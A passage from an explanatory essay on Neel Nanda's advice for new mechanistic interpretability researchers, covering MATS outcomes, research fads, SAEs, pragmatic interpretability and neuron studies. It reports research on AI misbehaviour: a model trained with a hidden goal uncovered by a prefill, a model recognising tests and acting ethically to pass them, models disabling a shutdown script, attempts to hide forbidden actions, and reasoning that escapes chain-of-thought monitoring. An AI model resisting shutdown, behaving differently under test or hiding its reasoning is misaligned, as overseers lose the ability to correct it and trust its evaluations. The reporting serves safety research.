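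Nanda largely concedes the point in a footnote. His curriculum prepares people for independent research, which is often good enough for academic labs, but most industry labs require much stronger engineering skills because researchers there share a large codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. The objection is a good one about careers, but it is a poor reason to start with a large training run, where each mistake would waste days. Someone who wants an industry job should plan to learn engineering later, for example by contributing to a large shared project.

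Nanda expected AI to automate deep engineering much more slowly than quick experimental code. That looks less certain after the AI-assisted work on TransformerLens, but employers may still want people who can judge AI-assisted code.

### Write-ups, mentors and PhDs

Nanda considers good public work the best credential for a newcomer, whether or not it comes from a prestigious programme. A blog post is enough to start with, and he thinks people overestimate how good a result must be for a preprint or a workshop paper. He advises building the write-up around one to three claims, with the evidence for each and why it matters. He suggests starting with a summary and expanding it into an outline before writing the full text. Readers will have much less context than the writer expects, so he recommends getting criticism from people who know research but not the project.

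A mentor can supply skills that a beginner lacks and that take a long time to learn, such as choosing a problem and knowing when to drop it. Nanda suggests writing to a paper's first author, who usually did most of the work, instead of the famous last author. The email should be short, identify the sender early, and ask for something small, such as a chat about the paper. A link to research that builds on the recipient's work helps a lot. Nanda answers requests for mentorship by telling people to apply to MATS.

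Nanda has no PhD and admits to some bias about them. In his view, a PhD offers unusual freedom and practice in setting a research agenda, but it takes four to six years that could be spent in an industry lab, and the quality of supervision varies enormously. He thinks the choice of supervisor or manager matters more than the choice between academia and industry, and that applicants should talk privately to a supervisor's current students. He told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that a PhD is an environment for gaining skills and that students should leave early if something better comes along. This advice is easier to follow in a field where employers care more about published work than degrees, and Nanda's own career is only one example.

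### Results from Nanda's MATS group

Nanda's own group at MATS is the closest thing to a test of this advice. In August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up. About 32 would then join a paid five-week online programme that resembles a short version of the 2025 guide, with three part-time weeks of study and mini-projects followed by a two-week sprint in pairs. About eight would continue to twelve weeks of full-time research in person. Each pair in this phase meets Nanda for 90 minutes a week and writes a paper.

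He reported that month that he had mentored 50 junior researchers, supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and had 15 papers at top conferences. He also reported that seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and that two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One alumnus, Joseph Bloom, is now the institute's Head of Model Transparency, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

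There are few newer figures. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same plan for the next round, with about 32 places online and about eight in person. MATS now says Nanda has worked with about 60 scholars, but it doesn't say how the 2026 groups have done. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, an index of his publications, lists several papers from ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but doesn't separate MATS projects from his other work.

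Five of the eight people in Nanda's mid-2025 cohort had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. Halfway through, some of the five had helped explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. This is good evidence that able people can start contributing to the field within months, though people new to interpretability may already have research experience. Of the 33 people Nanda lists from his four most recent cohorts at the time, 13 were master's students, PhD students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs in machine learning.

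These results still don't show that the written advice works on its own, because Nanda also selects and mentors the people involved. He picks people who have just done well at a short research project, then keeps roughly a quarter of them, based largely on a second project. Many of these people might have succeeded with different advice or none. When he began supervising, he was also surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made, which suggests that readers without one would progress more slowly.

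The people who leave after the online programme are a slightly better guide, because that part is mostly self-directed. Five of those who left the mid-2025 round at this point found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprints into papers. According to MATS, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who works for Nanda at Google DeepMind, has since offered to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take. The typical participant rated the programme as worth 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as what they would otherwise have done with the time. But Nanda had selected these people too, and he helped several of them afterwards. A fairer test would compare applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed out, but the published figures don't cover the people he turned down.

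## Why the recommended research topics changed

Nanda doesn't mind unfashionable topics in mini-projects, but for the longer sprints that follow, he warns about fads in the field, where a line of work is popular for a year or so and makes some progress, but turns out to have many limitations, and researchers move on to something newer. People who learn the field from papers a few years old can easily take up a topic just as experts are leaving it.

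### Three fads

Nanda counts some of his own research among the fads. He had trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to solve new ones, a phenomenon known as grokking. Nanda worked out that the trained network treats numbers as angles and adds them by combining rotations, with the help of identities such as

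cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Nanda no longer recommends studying toy models trained on algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. Researchers already know that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings about them will apply to real models. Unlike modular addition, most of what a language model does probably has no short exact solution.

Another fad is finding circuits among attention heads and layers. The John and Mary prompts in the patching program above imitate the best-known example, in which researchers identified the heads GPT-2 Small uses to pick the right name. Nanda still wants beginners to learn activation patching, but he complains that researchers who had found a circuit rarely knew what to do next. Heads and layers often have no single clear meaning, so a list of the important ones explained less than it seemed to. Because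 so many of these papers already exist, he thinks a new circuit is only worth publishing if it reveals something deeper and less obvious about the model.

The third fad Nanda lists is incremental work on SAEs, a choice he admits is more controversial. He means small improvements to their design, demonstrations that they can be applied to a new problem, and papers that pick a task just to see how SAEs do on it. He co-wrote some of these papers, which made sense to him while SAEs looked as if they might transform the field, but in his view SAEs have not done so.

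He doesn't discourage all work with SAEs. They can be one tool among several, especially when a researcher doesn't know what to look for, and he also welcomes substantially different ways of breaking activations into parts. He also exempts attribution graphs, which have the same aim as circuit research but connect features instead of components such as attention heads. To make one, a researcher approximates the model's MLPs with features that tend to have a clear meaning, then calculates how much each feature contributed to the others on one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph may show a feature for Texas leading to one for Austin, which is easier to interpret than a connection between two attention heads. Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, Nanda suggests using it to form a hypothesis and then testing it in another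 way, such as by changing the prompt.

### The case against complete explanations

Nanda used to be excited about ambitious reverse engineering, which aims to explain all or most of a model in terms a person can understand. By September 2025 he considered complete reverse engineering basically doomed. He thinks the research shows that models have some understandable high-level structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of increasingly niche heuristics.

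Partial understanding of a model can be useful even if complete understanding is out of reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten mechanisms account for 80% of a model's behaviour, a thousand more for 15%, and millions of others for the rest. The first ten may be enough to explain why the model deleted a file, but someone who wants a guarantee that it will never delete one can't ignore the last 5%, because one of those rare mechanisms might cause a deletion. The introduction to Nanda's July 2025 interview with Wiblin describes the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps.

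Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind gave more technical reasons that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Models now also act over many steps and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show the aim is impossible. The team accepts this and, in a milder verdict than "doomed", says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

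### DeepMind's results with SAEs

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they would turn any activation into a list of interpretable features. It judged them mainly by how well they could rebuild activations from a small number of features. One such measure is loss recovered, where the loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0. It rises to 8.0 if a researcher deletes the activations at one layer, but only to 3.2 if the researcher replaces them with the SAE's version. The SAE has then recovered

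(8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 96%

A better design might lower the 3.2 to 3.1 and raise the score to 98%. The team found designs that improved such scores, but couldn't say what the improvement meant for someone trying to understand a model, or what score would be good enough.

The team learned more from tasks that other methods could also do. In work published in March 2025, it tested classifiers that detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including an accidental one. If the harmful examples in its training data are mostly rude, it may partly learn to detect rudeness. A probe limited to a few SAE features seemed less likely to make this mistake, so the team expected it to work better on requests unlike those in training. That prediction was mostly wrong, and the ordinary probes did better. SAEs also did poorly at removing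 dangerous knowledge from models. The team mentions one study in which SAEs seemed to make better detectors of personal information, though they did worse on purely English text.

The DeepMind team then made SAEs a lower priority, but it still values them for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers in Nanda's MATS group were using SAEs to study false answers when they came across features that seemed to track whether a model recognised a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent facts about unfamiliar names or claim not to know familiar ones.

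The March results are strong evidence against using an SAE to detect a concept for which a researcher already has labelled examples. They provide much less evidence about discovery, where there are no labels to train an ordinary probe on.

### A game with a hidden goal

One of Nanda's favourite tests of interpretability is to compare it directly with other methods. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that didn't know the goal competed to find it. If interpretability reveals something real, the teams that use it should win. Those teams came first and third, but a team without sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came second, and Nanda concedes that the result is ambiguous.

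The runner-up team had access to the training data and could sample freely from the model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*. It found the goal with a prefill, in which a researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team's prefill looked like the start of a private note about what not to mention. Another team had only the access that a paying customer gets, and did not find the goal.

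With so few teams, the ranking may reflect skill or luck as much as method. The losing team also lacked other things besides access to the model's internals, so its failure isn't clear evidence for interpretability. The DeepMind team also objects that players received a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to create the goal, so some solutions amounted to a clever search through text. Researchers couldn't rely on finding such documents if a goal had arisen by accident.

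Anthropic has since partly answered this objection with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. AI agents using it were better at finding the cause of the same model's misbehaviour than agents using other methods, and they didn't need the training data.

### Pragmatic interpretability

The 2025 guide recommends work on realistic safety problems, on models that reason in writing before they answer, and on strange, unexplained behaviour. It also recommends comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks. Linear probes already do well on one such task, monitoring for users who are trying to make biological weapons, which they do with little compute. Nanda finds it a little embarrassing that the field's clearest practical success is a technique about ten years old.

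*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turns this list of topics into a procedure. The researcher starts with a North Star, the team's term for a goal that matters for the safety of future AI. Because future models aren't available yet, the researcher then chooses a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and would show progress towards the goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

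The team's main example is an Anthropic test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The researchers found that it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When they subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to stop one current model from doing so.

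The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. But the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the edit would have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but tells researchers to check for it.

Exploratory projects can begin without a proxy task. One MATS project compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and backtracked. The base model could also backtrack if someone wrote "Wait" for it, which suggested that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. The researchers then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning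 model's performance, which is much better evidence for the hypothesis than the original observation.

The team suggests deciding in advance how long to explore, and its own target is about two weeks. Researchers who still have no proxy task after a genuine effort should usually move on.

The statement is stricter than the 2025 guide about which models to study. In September, Nanda recommended models with deliberately implanted secrets or goals as a great introduction. In December, his team grouped such models with toy models and GPT-2 Small as too artificial to be a safe default for exploratory research, but still accepted them for projects with a convincing goal and proxy task. A learner can reasonably practise on them without meeting that requirement, then apply it to a serious project.

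### Replies from defenders of ambitious work

Some readers thought the procedure would discourage important science. One commenter on the DeepMind statement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. The team had already agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many were doing so, because they enjoy such work most. It also admitted that it was hard to tell how many people really work on ambitious reverse engineering.

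Its own example doesn't fully fit the procedure. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began the Sonnet 4.5 work by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. The DeepMind team thinks this approach works for him because he has excellent research taste and early access to new models. Few beginners have either, so a fixed time limit still makes sense for them.

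Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim four days after the statement, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks it is far from dead, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model, including his own team's work on models with few connections. He wants full understanding partly because it makes it much easier to work out what has gone wrong. A steering vector may stop a bad behaviour without showing why the behaviour arose, so nobody knows when the fix will fail. This is a good reason to want a mechanism, but it doesn't address the DeepMind team's doubt about whether researchers can find one for a large model with reasonable effort.

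*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the scoring because interpretability takes a lot of resources, so pragmatic researchers have to compare it with less demanding methods that don't look inside the model. The projects that beat those methods survive, and they may not be the ones that explain the most. The risk is real, but the DeepMind team allows proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in actual behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

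### New evidence about neurons

The strongest recent challenge to Nanda's pessimism came in October and November 2026, when researchers at Goodfire and fellows at Anthropic reported that individual neurons (single units inside an MLP) are more interpretable than most of the field had believed. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because the same neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

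In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. He helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition in an image model, and now thinks he misread it. He argues that neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts often detect one concept that has expanded to include related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. He calls the new figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

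The most detailed numbers come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to and tested the descriptions in several ways:

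- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.
- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

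The last two tests are harder to pass than the first, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Together they are good evidence that many neurons have a describable function, which weakens the case for training an SAE before studying anything else.

These results don't yet refute Nanda's view of the long tail, because the descriptions work best for strong activations and the tail may well be in the weak ones. A 2.9% rise in loss is also not necessarily small. One rule of thumb is that loss is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.05. A 2.9% difference in loss then corresponds to a 1.029²⁰ ≈ 1.8-fold difference in computing power, so removing the weak activations would make the model about as good as one trained with a little over half the computing power. This is only a rough comparison, because the rule comes from much older models. Knowing what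 each neuron detects is also only part of an explanation, as researchers still have to work out how the neurons combine.

The work has attracted both disagreement and commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. The findings make a topic that looked exhausted worth studying again, and checking Goodfire's descriptions on another open model would be a good project for a newcomer.

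### Anthropic's new priorities and unwritten reasoning

Anthropic's interpretability team, long committed to a full understanding of neural networks, has moved closer to Nanda's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had turned over the past year to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now investigates cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and still does some basic research. Two leading teams now favour near-term safety work, which is weak evidence for Nanda's choice of problems. They did not reach this view independently, since the DeepMind team's 2025 statement thanks Lindsey for influencing its thinking. Both teams also face similar pressures as parts of AI companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what everyone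 else should study.

Lindsey's reasons also count against part of Nanda's advice on methods. Nanda tells researchers to begin with black-box methods, such as talking to the model, varying the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. His evidence is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal. When the model learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. A different group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted with the clearer instruction, so this explanation doesn't cover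 every model.

Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose one in ten suspicious actions has a bad motive, and the written reasoning reveals a bad motive 80% of the time. Innocent-looking reasoning then lowers the chance of a bad motive from 10% to about 2%. If the reasoning reveals a bad motive only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%.

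Reading the model's reasoning first, as Nanda recommends, still makes sense because it takes minutes and often suggests a hypothesis. But researchers can now conclude less when the reasoning shows nothing suspicious, so probes and other methods that use activations are more important as a second check. The Gemini result is more reliable than it would be if the team had only read the reasoning, because changing the prompt tested the explanation directly. The 2026 findings concern the largest commercial models, so a beginner using a small open model should test how much of its reasoning it writes down before assuming the findings apply.

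### Is the field too crowded?

Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other safety work. In his 2025 guide, he similarly suggests that readers whose main concern is safety consider AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model working against its developers, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. He thinks both are neglected by comparison. This advice is more credible because he also uses the guide to recruit for his own interpretability group.

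Although the field is popular by the standards of a small profession, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Some topics within the field are also more popular than others. The DeepMind team thought in December 2025 that a researcher could have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs.

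A newcomer who is mainly curious about neural networks has little reason to be put off. Someone who mainly wants to reduce the risks from AI should try a short project in another area before committing to this one, especially since much of the training carries over. Probes are useful for monitoring in AI control, for example, and careful experiments are useful in every area. However, Nanda's judgement is more than a year old, and interpretability may have become less crowded relative to the available work because Anthropic increasingly needs people who can investigate misbehaving models.
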